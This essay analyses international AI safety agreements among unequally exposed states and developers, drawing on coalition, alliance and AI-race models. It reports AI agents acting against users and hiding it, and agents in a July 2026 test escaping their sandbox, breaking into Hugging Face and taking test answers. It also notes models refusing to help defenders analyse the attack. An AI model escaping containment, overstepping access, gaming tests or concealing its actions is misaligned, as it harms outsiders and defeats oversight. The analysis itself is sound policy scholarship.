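# Agreement among states and AI developers unequally exposed to AI risks

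## Who is exposed to harm from AI, and what an agreement must achieve

International agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) are commitments by states, and sometimes by companies, to limit or supervise how they build and use AI systems. They range from summit declarations that carry no penalty to proposed treaties with inspectors. The parties to these agreements are in very unequal positions. Only a few companies develop frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time), and most of them are American or Chinese. Most states have no such developer and use models built elsewhere, and they would have to live with the consequences if one of those models caused serious damage.

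Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues call this disparity stark in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, and point out that it leaves worldwide cooperation on safety to a few decision-makers. Those who could prevent a harm are often not those who would suffer most from it, and it is not obvious why they should take on the burden of preventing it.

### Harms that cross borders

Most of the argument concerns four harms. A cyberattack that uses AI can start in one country and shut down a hospital in another. Biological misuse means someone uses AI to help make or release a pathogen, and the outbreak can spread far from the country the model came from. Loss of control means AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways the operators cannot stop. A military accident could begin when an AI system misreads radar data and leads one government to fire on another that had no plan to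 attack.

More than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio reviewed the research on such risks for the International AI Safety Report, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). They found that 23% of high-performing biological AI tools had potential for misuse, and that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had reached the top 5% in cybersecurity competitions, according to Fattahi's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has documented real incidents relevant to loss of control. In 44 cases, agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, and in some they tried to hide what they had done, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

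How badly AI harms a state depends a good deal on its defences. A rich state can replace insecure software, stockpile vaccines and rescue a bank. A state with old computers and a weak health service can do much less. A developer is better protected still, because it sees what its model can do before anyone else and can repair its own systems first. It also keeps the model's revenue, while much of the damage from a failure would fall on people who were never its customers.

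The inequality in exposure may shrink as the harm gets bigger. The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from a series of meetings of scientists called the International Dialogues on AI Safety, warned that loss of control or malicious use could be catastrophic for all of humanity. If that is right, a leading power's defences would not help it much in the worst case, and it would be about as exposed as a poor state. People sometimes disagree about AI treaties only because one side is picturing a run of cyberattacks and the other a catastrophe.

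### Exposure, perception and cost

Someone who says that a state "has little at stake" in AI safety could be referring to its exposure, its threat perception or its burden of restraint. Exposure is the harm a state or company would suffer if an AI risk came about, given its defences. Threat perception is how likely and how severe a government, company or public believes that harm to be. The burden of restraint is the money, security or lead over rivals that a party gives up by keeping a commitment.

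A country's perception of its exposure to a risk can change while the exposure stays the same. West Germany changed its policy on acid rain in the early 1980s, when Germans learned how much damage their forests had already suffered. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (2002) use this example in *National Self-interest* to show that vulnerability alone may not lead a government to act, because it must first know that it is vulnerable. Surveys about the dangers of AI measure perception, so a country with a frightened public may or may not be exposed.

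An AI developer that holds back a model loses a great deal if its rivals press on, and much less if they wait too. The loss from restraint therefore depends partly on the agreement itself, and on whether each side believes that the other is complying. By contrast, a power station that fits a sulphur filter pays roughly the same price whatever power stations abroad do.

That is why verification, which means checking that parties do what they promised, comes up in nearly every proposal. IDAIS lists independent audits, software records and mechanisms on AI chips as possible methods. Another worry is free-riding, in which a party benefits from others' safety measures without contributing. Blomquist and colleagues expect it in AI because a company that takes safety measures bears their cost, while everyone benefits. A side payment is money, access or another benefit that gives a reluctant party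 enough reason to join.

### Pushers, intermediates, draggers and bystanders

In 1994, Sprinz and Vaahtoranta published a classification of states to explain why some governments press for strict environmental treaties and others resist them. Their classification groups states by how vulnerable they are to environmental damage and how much it would cost them to cut their pollution.

| | Low vulnerability | High vulnerability |
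|---|---|---|
| **Low cost of action** | Bystander: could act cheaply but has little reason to | Pusher: leads the demand for strict rules |
| **High cost of action** | Dragger: resists strict rules | Intermediate: wants protection but finds it expensive |

The classification has a mixed record. It largely predicted states' positions in the ozone negotiations. On acid rain in Europe, it explained the pushers well, but states in the other three boxes mostly did little, whichever box they were in. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta report a 1995 study by Rowlands that applied it to the climate policies of 24 countries and found that 11 behaved as predicted. Random guessing among the study's three kinds of response would have got about eight right. Kawashima's interviews suggest that the classification misses the role of political leaders, who pushed for emissions cuts in the Netherlands, Germany and Japan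 regardless of the evidence on damage or cost. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta offer it only as a first approximation. They don't treat the boxes as permanent, since falling costs made states more willing to accept strict rules on ozone.

Placing AI actors in the table takes judgement, because exposure to AI is much harder to measure than sulphur in rain. A leading power such as the United States has a high cost of restraint, since it has a lead to lose. Its exposure is harder to judge. In absolute terms it is huge. *International Inequality and Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Murphy, 2026) cites a model in which a one-day attack on one large bank's access to the American payment system could cut the country's annual output by 17%. But the United States also has money, capable agencies and early warning, so it is probably a dragger on everyday cyberattacks and closer to an intermediate on loss of control.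 It might also supply some safety without any treaty because, as Blomquist and colleagues note, a great power can gain enough from a public good to pay for it whatever others do.

A middle power without frontier developers is a pusher, because it has a modern economy to protect and no frontier company to hold back. It is an unusual pusher, because it has almost nothing of its own to restrain and can only press others to act. States that pushed for cleaner air could begin by cutting their own emissions.

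A poor state with weak cyber and health defences is highly exposed. Whether it is a pusher or an intermediate depends on what the agreement requires of it. A limit on frontier development would burden it very little. Safety requirements that hold back the use of AI against poverty would burden it somewhat, a danger that Blomquist and colleagues raise. If it must also pay for new defences, it is an intermediate, and side payments are the obvious remedy.

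A developer would mostly count as a dragger, though Sprinz and Vaahtoranta did not have companies in mind. Restraint would reduce its revenue and might put it behind its rivals, while much of the harm from AI would fall on others. In the pollution cases, however, states with an economic interest in selling clean-up technology favoured stricter rules. A developer that sells security tools, or that is ahead on safety, might likewise welcome rules that its rivals find hard to meet. None of the four fits the bystander category. A small, well-defended state with no AI industry would come closest.

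### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents escaped a closed environment where OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, was testing their hacking ability. They reached the internet, entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and took solutions to the test from its database, according to OpenAI (2026). OpenAI had left off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities.

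Hugging Face, which was not running the test, detected the intrusion, began to contain it and made it public before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. A week after that announcement, OpenAI added that the agents had also used accounts on four other services. By 31 July the news had reached official channels in Thailand, where ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) reported that the incident had affected more organisations than OpenAI first said.

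OpenAI responded with stricter controls on its research systems "at the cost of research velocity". OpenAI bears this small slowdown, while companies like Hugging Face get much of the benefit of its restraint. A rival that runs similar tests without such controls avoids the delay.

Hugging Face's defence was harder because the leading American AI models refused to analyse data from the attack, as they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company turned to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, as Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026) reports. Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf later argued that defenders need such tools within hours or even minutes, without first applying for access. An agreement that only restricted access to powerful models could therefore leave some parties more exposed than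 before, especially those with no models of their own.

The incident is only partial evidence about international agreements, because both companies are American and people stopped the agents, so control was not fully lost. But it does show that a test can harm an outsider that had no say in it.

### The cryptography disclosure

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, another American developer, announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

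The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Others found out later and in less detail. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, called for faster upgrades on 2 December. A day later a British official confirmed a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms in use, but gave no specifics, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*.

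Every country can protect its systems against quantum computers by moving to post-quantum cryptography, but some will finish years before others. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to convert their own systems by the first half of 2027. The NCSC, Britain's cyber security agency, kept its target of 1 January 2031 for the highest-priority work, and CNA gives 2035 as the date for completing the rest. About 70% of British internet traffic already has the protection. Murphy, writing in June 2026, cites an estimate of $7.1 billion for the American federal government's upgrade alone. Murphy sees three options for poorer states, all bad: accept the vulnerability, take critical systems off the internet, or cut other state functions to pay for the change.

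A rule from the cryptographer Michele Mosca, which Murphy explains, shows how a slow upgrade turns into exposure. Let *X* be the number of years for which data must stay secret, *Y* the years the upgrade will take, and *Z* the years until someone can break the old cryptography. Some data is already at risk if

*X* + *Y* > *Z*,

because an adversary can copy it now and decrypt it later. Suppose that health records must stay private for ten years and that the old cryptography will hold for fifteen. A state that upgrades in three years is safe, since 10 + 3 is less than 15. A state that needs eight years is not. If AI research then cuts *Z* to twelve, the quick state has one year's worth of exposed records and the slow state has six. These numbers are only an illustration, and the two companies have not said how far their findings shorten *Z* for anyone.

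Perceptions differed even among people who took the danger seriously. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA spoke of a "significant threat", while a joint statement by the NSA and two other American bodies denied that the threat was immediate and widespread. In Britain the argument was about the remedy. LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists* reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham planned to press for international guardrails at the G20 summit in Miami. The opposition leader Kemi Badenoch replied that nobody could stop the technology existing and that Britain should concentrate on protecting itself. An exposed state can therefore spend its money and attention on its own defences instead of becoming a pusher.

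The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). Both appear to be continuing. In their statement, they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries, and add that American labs are not the only ones in the field. Early discovery does give defenders time, but thieves could steal the findings from the labs, a risk that CBS News mentions. A developer could also defend almost any dangerous research by saying that others will do it anyway. That defence would be much weaker if each side could check that the other had stopped.

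### Two questions for the evidence

It is unclear whether parties this unequal can agree on anything that matters. Most of the restraint that others want would have to come from a leading power and its developers, and the others have mainly money, market access and political pressure to bargain with.

Even if they do agree, they may not keep the agreement. No world authority can compel a great power to comply, so the agreement would have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member prefers to keep it. Coalition theory tries to state exactly when this is the case. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta extended their classification to compliance, and they expect a pusher that signs a treaty to comply fully or do more than it promised, and a dragger that signs to comply little or not at all. In AI, the likely draggers are the parties whose compliance matters most.

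## Theory of coalitions whose members have unequal stakes

Economists have studied self-enforcing agreements mostly in connection with pollution. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) found that such agreements achieve little when many countries share a resource.

A coalition lasts if no member would gain by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would gain by joining (external stability). Both tests come from research on price-fixing cartels. In the standard model, each state first decides whether to join. Members then choose the efforts that are best for the coalition as a whole, while each outsider does what is best for itself. If a member leaves, the others stay together but do a little less, because they stop taking its interests into account. For AI, "effort" would include testing, security and holding back dangerous models.

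### Why coalitions of identical states stay small

Suppose that ten identical states face a shared danger. Each gains one point for every unit of effort that any of them makes. Making *q* units costs a state *q*²/2 points, so each further unit costs more than the last. (These numbers are illustrative, like those in the later worked examples, and come from no published study.)

Acting alone, each state makes one unit of effort and ends up with 9.5 points. If all ten cooperate, each makes ten units and ends up with 50. But a state that left the coalition would get 81.5 points, because it would go back to one unit and still benefit from the nine units that each of the others would make. Every member has the same incentive to leave, so the coalition of ten does not hold.

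A smaller coalition can. A state that leaves a coalition of *m* members loses 2(*m* − 1) points, because it makes *m* − 1 fewer units itself and each of the *m* − 1 remaining members makes one unit fewer. It saves (*m*² − 1)/2 points in costs. It prefers to stay, or is at least indifferent, if

2(*m* − 1) ≥ (*m*² − 1)/2,

which is true only up to *m* = 3. The saving grows with the square of the coalition's size, and the loss only in proportion to it. Three cooperating states out of ten close about 12% of the gap in total payoff between no cooperation and full cooperation.

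Other assumptions change the limit slightly. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews three decades of this work and reports that the early models typically produced coalitions of two or three members, and a later version at most four. Some models produce larger coalitions, but mainly where cooperation would add little, a pattern Barrett called the paradox of cooperation.

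Whether a member leaves depends largely on what the remaining members would do next. If they dissolved the treaty, the leaver would fall back to 9.5 points, so nobody would leave. But the other nine would have 41.5 points each if they kept the treaty and only 9.5 if they dissolved it, so a threat to dissolve it is hard to believe.

An agreement between the United States and China alone would cover most frontier models, so a limit of three members is less discouraging for AI than it might seem. It is harder to tell whether two states with different stakes would accept the same terms.

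### Two states with unequal exposure

Take just two states, and let state *i* gain *b*ᵢ points from each unit of effort, whoever makes it. The more exposed a state is, the larger its *b*. Its payoff is

*b*ᵢ(*q*₁ + *q*₂) − *q*ᵢ²/2.

Without an agreement, each state makes *b*ᵢ units, since the next unit would cost it more than it gains. With full cooperation, each makes *b*₁ + *b*₂ units because it also counts the other's benefit.

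| Exposure of the two states | Payoffs without agreement | Payoffs with full cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 6 and 6 | 8 and 8 |
| 1 and 3 | 3.5 and 7.5 | 0 and 16 |

When both states have an exposure of 2, each makes two units alone and four under the agreement. Both gain, and neither wants to leave.

When the exposures are 1 and 3, total exposure is the same and full cooperation still means four units each. The less exposed state now gains 8 points from the joint effort and spends 8 on its own share, so it ends up with nothing. It refuses, because it would have 3.5 points without the agreement. The agreement holds only if the more exposed state pays it at least 3.5 points. Cooperation raises the more exposed state's own total from 7.5 to 16, so it can pay up to 8.5. Any payment between 3.5 and 8.5 leaves both better off.

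Cooperation adds 5 points in total for the unequal pair and only 4 for the equal pair. Inequality makes the agreement more valuable but also harder to reach. Even modest inequality can prevent full cooperation without payment. *The Anti-paradox of Cooperation* (Finus and McGinty, 2015) derives a general condition for internal stability in a model of the same form. Under that condition, two states with equal costs sustain full cooperation without payment only if one state's exposure is at most √2 (about 1.4) times the other's.

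The two states could also agree to a less demanding target. Suppose the less exposed state makes two units instead of four, and the more exposed state makes four. Their payoffs are then 4 and 10, so both gain without side payments. The total of 14 is less than the 16 from full cooperation but more than the 11 without an agreement. Finus and McGinty describe earlier models in which modest or uniform targets enlarge coalitions for much the same reason. A weak AI agreement without side payments may therefore be a sensible bargain between unequal parties.

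None of this protects against secret cheating, because internal stability assumes that the others notice and respond when a member leaves. If one of the two equal states secretly went back to two units while its partner still made four, it would have 10 points instead of 8. Outsiders can measure the smoke from a power station, but a developer could train a model in secret, so an AI agreement can pass the stability test in theory and still fail for lack of verification.

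### What payments change in larger groups

Models with more states support most of what the two-state example suggests. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018) modelled countries that differ in their sensitivity to pollution and found that these differences don't make coalitions larger. Stable coalitions, where they exist, are very small.

Pavlova and de Zeeuw (2012), in *Asymmetries in international environmental agreements*, let countries differ both in the damage they suffer and in what they gain from polluting. They found large coalitions that hold without payments, but these have to include countries that suffer little damage, profit a lot from emissions and contribute hardly anything. A small coalition of countries whose contributions matter does better. An AI declaration with a hundred signatures could likewise be large because it includes many signatories that contribute little.

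Finus and McGinty allowed any pattern of inequality and found an exception. In one of their examples, which they admit is extreme, two of ten states receive 84% of the benefits and can contribute at less than a thousandth of the others' cost. All ten stay in the agreement without any payment, and total effort is 2.4 times what it would be without an agreement. The two states contribute most of the effort willingly because they also get most of the benefit.

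In the opposite pattern, the states that could act most cheaply have the least to gain. Stable coalitions then have fewer than three members without payments, but with payments the gains can be very large, because a more exposed state can get more safety for its money by buying effort abroad than by adding to its own. In the two-state example, the last unit of effort before any agreement cost the more exposed state 3 points and the less exposed state only 1.

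Which pattern fits AI depends on the type of harm. If loss of control would hurt a leading power as badly as anyone, the party best able to act also has a strong reason to do so, as in Finus and McGinty's favourable example. A leading power is better defended against everyday cyberattacks, so states that want it to act on them would probably have to offer something in return.

McGinty (2007), in *International environmental agreements among asymmetric nations*, simulated 20 unequal countries that could compensate one another through tradable pollution permits. When benefits and costs were of similar size, stable coalitions closed 47% of the gap in emissions between no cooperation and full cooperation, compared with 5% when countries were identical. They closed 72% of the gap in payoffs, compared with 9% for identical countries.

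*Model of an International Environmental Agreement Among Asymmetric Nations* (Singer and Musacchio 2010) applies McGinty's model to space debris, with 12 countries or groups of countries that launch satellites at very different rates. Members that do less than their share of the work pay into a common fund, and members that do more receive money from it. The best stable coalition, made up of the three biggest launchers and the three smallest, removed 46% as many dead satellites as full cooperation would. Space debris is an easier case than AI because the countries that launch the most satellites also have the most satellites to lose.

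These models assume that the payer can find the right price and trusts the recipient to deliver. The payer also needs money, and a state that is highly exposed to AI risk is not necessarily wealthy.

Penalties for leaving could serve part of the same purpose. In an example from Grabisch and colleagues, three countries suffer from pollution and a fourth does not. With no penalty, only pairs of exposed countries are stable, and the unexposed country never gains by joining an existing coalition. A penalty of at least 1.424 points, the amount the unexposed country would gain by leaving, keeps all four together. But a penalty for leaving can't make any country join. If countries look only one step ahead, the full coalition forms only when the unexposed country starts the process, which happens about one time in five. Otherwise two exposed countries pair up and the others stay out.

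Grabisch and colleagues also propose a rule for dividing the proceeds that pays each country what it added to the coalition's total when it joined. In the full coalition, the unexposed country gets 4.5 points, the same as it would have had alone, so the three exposed countries share the whole gain. An actual dragger would probably hold out for more, and it could do so because the agreement needs its participation.

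### Who pays for a common defence

Members of military alliances usually want the same thing but argue about who should pay for it. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) argued in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* that the member which values the common defence most will pay more than its share of the benefits. They did not attribute this to generosity or to bad faith among the smaller members.

In one example, two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, can buy defence at the same price, but Big Atlantis values it more and would buy more if it stood alone. Once they are allied, what either buys protects both. Big Atlantis still buys the amount it would have bought alone, which is more than Little Atlantis would have bought for itself, so Little Atlantis buys nothing. In a more realistic version, where spending on defence makes a country feel poorer, Little Atlantis contributes, but less than its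 share.

The same thing happens in the two-state example before any agreement. The state with an exposure of 3 gets 75% of the benefits and bears 90% of the costs. Zeckhauser later gave the example of Saudi Arabia, which cut oil production disproportionately to keep the price up for every member of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. Saudi Arabia contributed restraint, which makes the case an interesting parallel for AI.

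Olson and Zeckhauser tested their theory on NATO. Critics doubt that large allies are exploited. As E-International Relations notes, a large military budget can also increase a country's influence over its allies, support its arms industry and serve its other interests. A leading AI power might similarly be willing to do more than its share of the safety work if that let it write the rules.

The theory expects a country to cut back on defence when its allies do more, except in an all-out war, when it may value defence too highly to do so. Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while American forces grew. If governments came to see AI as a comparable danger, free-riding might shrink without any change in the treaty. In calmer times, the theory predicts that the most worried state will contribute the most, provided that it has a useful way to contribute. For a middle power without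 frontier developers, that would mean payments, research or better defences.

### Total effort, best effort and the weakest member

So far, every unit of effort has counted equally, whoever made it. But some kinds of safety depend on the best single effort, and others on the effort of the weakest member. Blomquist and colleagues apply this distinction to AI, suggesting that shared safety standards need contributions from everyone, that a breakthrough in making systems reliable needs only one success, and that basic monitoring is only as good as the monitoring in the most careless country.

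The two-state example can be adapted to each case by changing the definition of common effort. The table gives the two states' combined payoff without an agreement and with full cooperation. In the weakest-member case, the payoff without an agreement is based on the assumption that the states still match each other's effort.

| What safety depends on | Exposures 2 and 2 | Exposures 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
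| Total effort | 12, then 16 | 11, then 16 |
| Best single effort | 6, then 8 | 7.5, then 8 |
| Weakest member's effort | 4, then 4 | 3, then 4 |

Unequal stakes help when the outcome depends on the best single effort. Two equally exposed states would each prefer the other to do the work, but if one is much more exposed, it goes ahead alone and achieves nearly as much as an agreement would. A technique for controlling AI systems or a vaccine against an engineered pathogen could be a good of this kind. The post-quantum cryptography standards are certainly an example, since every country can use them once someone has designed them.

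Once a discovery is made, the difficulty lies in installing and sharing it. Poorer states may find installation hard to afford, as with the post-quantum upgrade, and some inventors may prefer to keep their discovery to themselves. Blomquist and colleagues point out that research into how a model works can help make it more capable as well as safer, so a leading power could see a safety technique as an advantage worth guarding.

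When the member that does the least sets the result for everyone, unequal exposure does harm. Two equally exposed states can reach the best outcome without a treaty, as long as each trusts the other to do its part. With exposures of 1 and 3, the less exposed state stops at one unit of effort, and anything the other does beyond that is wasted. To get both up to two units, the more exposed state has to pay its partner between 0.5 and 1.5 points.

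Biological misuse fits this pattern because one poorly guarded model is enough to help someone make a pathogen. Loss of control does too, at least once several developers can build systems dangerous enough to cause it, because the careful developers' restraint achieves little if a careless one builds the same system. One brilliant team may be enough to find a method of control, but every developer then has to use it. The risk of a military accident between two rivals also depends on the less reliable of their two warning systems.

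Everyday cyberattacks are closer to the total-effort case, because each company that fixes its software or blocks misuse prevents some attacks. But attackers can move to whichever model has the weakest safeguards, and Blomquist and colleagues warn that developers might move to countries with laxer rules. A treaty that left these gaps open would lose some of the benefit of its members' efforts.

For the gravest harms, then, exposed states have reason to worry more about the least careful developer than about the average one. Each company that catches up with the frontier gives them another developer to worry about.

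### Members who fear different things

Coalition models treat exposure as a known number, but governments act on what they believe their exposure to be. The literature on alliances contains more work on partners who disagree about where the danger is.

The political scientist Glenn Snyder argued in 1984 that every ally fears both abandonment, in which a partner leaves or fails to help, and entrapment, in which a partner drags it into a conflict over interests it doesn't share. Relieving one fear tends to make the other worse, because an ally that commits itself more firmly is less likely to be abandoned but more likely to be pulled into a partner's conflict. The ally that depends more on the partnership usually worries more about abandonment.

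A middle power that relies on American AI could fear that Washington might cut off its access to the best models or withhold a security discovery. It could also fear that tying itself more closely to the United States to prevent this might draw it into a contest with China that it would rather avoid.

*Why alliances endure or collapse* (Walt, 1997) lists three common reasons why alliances end: members change their view of the threat, find other ways to protect themselves, or begin to doubt their partners. All three could affect an AI agreement. Several years without harm could make the danger seem exaggerated. A state that had finished securing its own networks would have less reason to support restraint elsewhere. And because software is easy to hide, doubts about a partner would be hard to settle.

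Walt also identifies what holds alliances together under strain: strong leaders who discourage defection, well-developed institutions and a sense of shared identity. An agreement that included both the United States and China could hardly count on shared identity and would depend heavily on institutions. Scholars disagree about how far institutions can preserve an alliance. Engelsberg Ideas' *Regime change and the breaking of alliances* contrasts the view that alliances break when the balance of power shifts with the view that institutions make them durable by making cheating less worthwhile and later cooperation easier.

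*The origins of alliances*, Walt's study of the Middle East between 1955 and 1979, found that states usually join together against whatever threatens them most. If rival governments thought uncontrolled AI was the main threat, the theory would predict that they would cooperate. If each thought the main threat was the other's lead in AI, it would predict two opposing camps, each with a reason to go faster. This could happen even if both governments were equally exposed to loss of control. A side payment would not fix it, because the money would go to the state that the payer fears.

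The theory implies that compensation can work when two states agree about the danger but one would suffer less from it. If they disagree about what the danger is, shared evidence and inspections probably have to come first.

### Should the exposed pay those who cause the risk?

On efficiency alone, the more exposed state should pay the less exposed one. In the two-state example, a payment raises the combined payoff from 11 to 16 and leaves neither state worse off. The size of the payment determines how the states split the extra 5 points but doesn't affect how much effort they make. A payment of 4 would divide the costs in proportion to the benefits, with the less exposed state bearing a quarter. It would also leave the more exposed state with 12 points, compared with 7.5 if that state refused to pay on principle.

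Many people will find such payments outrageous when the recipient created the danger. We do not normally expect a family to pay the factory upstream to stop poisoning its water. Blomquist and colleagues worry that calling safety a global public good could blur the responsibility of the developers and states that lead the field. In the climate negotiations, a similar complaint led to the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities".

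The objection reveals an assumption behind the minimum payment of 3.5 points. That figure is what the less exposed state would have had if it were free to do as it liked, so starting from it treats the freedom to impose risks on others as something the state owns and may sell. If the state were liable for the harm it caused abroad, the bargaining would start somewhere else, and it might have to pay its neighbours for permission to take the risk. Economic theory can show that a deal is possible under either arrangement, but not which arrangement is just.

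Paying developers to hold back also has practical dangers. A developer that expects compensation has a reason to exaggerate what restraint would cost it, or to begin a dangerous project so that someone will pay it to stop. A poor state may be highly exposed to AI risk but have little to offer, and a rule that the exposed must pay could move money from some of the world's poorest governments to some of its richest companies.

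A developer that secures its models against theft, or keeps a hacking test inside its own network, is avoiding harm to others, and it's hard to see why the potential victims should pay for that. A state that gives up a valuable and otherwise lawful line of research for everyone's benefit has a better claim to compensation. Parties will often disagree about which case applies, and a leading power can refuse to sign whether or not its claim is fair. Exposed states may then have to choose between paying more than they think they owe and going without the agreement's protection.

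## Models of AI races and treaties between a leader and a follower

In the coalition models, a state that leaves an agreement saves money and makes everyone a little less safe. In a race, it might also build the most powerful AI first, which could give it an advantage its rivals never overcome, but hurrying makes a disaster more likely. Most models of AI races have a leader, which is ahead in capability, and a follower, which is trying to catch up. Far fewer include the possibility that a disaster hurts one party more than the other.

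*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that many later researchers adapted. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If that team chose a safety level of 0.8, it has an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of causing a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at less than that, depending on how hostile the teams are, and a disaster at 0.

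In an example with two teams, each team's capability can be anything from 0 to 1, and each team considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster. The formulas give a 50% chance of disaster if the teams know neither team's capability, and 67% if they know both. If they consider a rival's success only half as bad as a disaster, the chances fall to 0% and 42%.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) point out in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that this model assumes every company is equally exposed to a disaster, which might be the case if the disaster led to a complete ban on the technology. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) assume nearly the opposite in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*. Their companies differ in how many rivals they compete with, and a disaster takes away only the risk-takers' benefits. A careful company keeps what it earned,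 so their model cannot represent a victim like Hugging Face.

### A leader that pauses and a follower that races

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) tested a common objection to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every economically relevant field. The objection is that each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* they model two states that each choose once between racing and pausing. A state that pauses takes every precaution, which slows it down but leaves it in the contest.

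Their result depends on four variables: the capability gap between the states, the winner's advantage, the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence, and uncertainty about whether anyone can build it. They set the value of winning safely at 1 and allow the harm from a catastrophe to be much larger than 1. They assume that a state that wins by racing causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers.

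Four situations can follow. In "Safe Harmony" both states pause, because they fear catastrophe more than losing. In "Preemption" both race. In "Trust" each would pause if it expected the other to and race otherwise, so either mutual pausing or mutual racing can last. In "Subversion" the leader pauses and the follower races.

Subversion is the most interesting case for unequal parties. The following example of how it arises applies the paper's formulas to one particular lead, and its figures do not appear in the paper. Suppose the winner takes everything, the leader's advantage is 0.2 and uncertainty is 0.1. The leader wins 88% of the time if both states behave alike. If it pauses while the follower races, it still wins 62% of the time, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 15% to about 6%. Pausing is worthwhile for the leader if it thinks a catastrophe would be more than 1.35 times as bad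 as winning would be good.

If the leader pauses, the follower has a 12% chance of winning if it also pauses and a 38% chance if it races. It will race unless it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 3.56 times as bad as winning would be good. If both states think it would be twice as bad, the leader pauses and the follower races.

Roussel and colleagues give both states the same cost of catastrophe and leave differing beliefs to future work. But each state's decision depends only on its own cost, so their formulas also work when the costs differ. One state's cost could be lower because it is better defended or less worried.

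| Cost to the leader | Cost to the follower | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Both race |
| 2 | 2 | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 4 | 4 | Both pause |
| 4 | 1 | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 1 | 4 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust |

In this example the follower's view of the danger matters more than the leader's. A leader this far ahead would join a mutual pause however little it feared catastrophe, because it expects to win anyway. But if the follower has little fear of catastrophe, there is no agreement, even if the leader is frightened. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, but most of their evidence comes from American polls, open letters and steps by Western governments. If China is the follower, its government's view would decide whether there is an agreement, and this evidence is of little help in judging that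 view.

The thresholds depend heavily on the inputs. If racing carried a 5% risk of catastrophe instead of 15%, the follower would pause only if the harm from a catastrophe were 5.9 or more. At a 30% risk, 1.8 would be enough. The follower's threshold also drops, from 3.56 to 2.19, when the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, so a leader could bring a follower into a pause by promising it a share of the benefits.

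Bova and colleagues studied a promise of this kind between companies, a "windfall clause" under which the winner gives away part of any enormous profit. In the Armstrong model, a winner with a lead of 0.4 over a bitter rival chooses a safety level of 0.4. If all the companies pledge half the prize to causes worth 60% as much to them as keeping the money, the winner chooses 0.64. The pledge only works if the losers believe that the winner will pay, even though it may by then be powerful enough to refuse.

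*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, more bleakly, that the size of the disaster has no effect on the decision to deploy. In a nuclear standoff, a state that waits survives, so the worse a war would be, the more a state would need to gain from striking first. In an AI race, a state that waits still suffers the full disaster if its rival's system fails. The harm from a disaster therefore cancels out when the state compares deploying with waiting. The same would be true if the two states were unequally exposed.

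These models disagree mainly about whether one state's caution makes the world safer. In Roussel and colleagues' model it does, because a careful leader may still finish first. But if a state's caution only lets an equally dangerous rival win, fear of catastrophe gives it no reason to hold back alone. A country close to the frontier is probably in the first situation. A distant follower is probably in neither, because its system may never be the one that matters. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that a follower doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up, provided that it is not very capable or that its rivalry with the leader is only moderately hostile. Subversion is more of a worry when the follower is strong and the hostility is high.

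### How much time a state has to answer a breach

The states in these models choose once, so no state can join a pause and secretly resume work a year later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this kind of cheating. A leader and a follower agree to stop improving their most capable AI while continuing safety research, and each has to worry that the other will cheat.

Gan begins with catch-up time, the number of months a leader could stand still before the follower drew level. This is longer than the leader's head start. A follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from what the leader has already done, and the second source dries up as the gap closes. If *u* is the follower's speed from learning divided by its speed from its own research when the leader stops, then

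catch-up time ÷ head start = (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u*.

A follower that gets four times as much from the leader as from its own work takes about twice its original lag to catch up. In Gan's main example, the follower starts six months behind and takes 12 months to catch up.

The response window is the time a party has to act after a rival secretly breaks an agreement and before the breach becomes decisive. Gan calculates it as the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. During the pause, the window shrinks even if nobody cheats, while the visible gap between the two countries stays the same. It shrinks because both countries keep adding chips, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. In the example, computing capacity doubles every six months.

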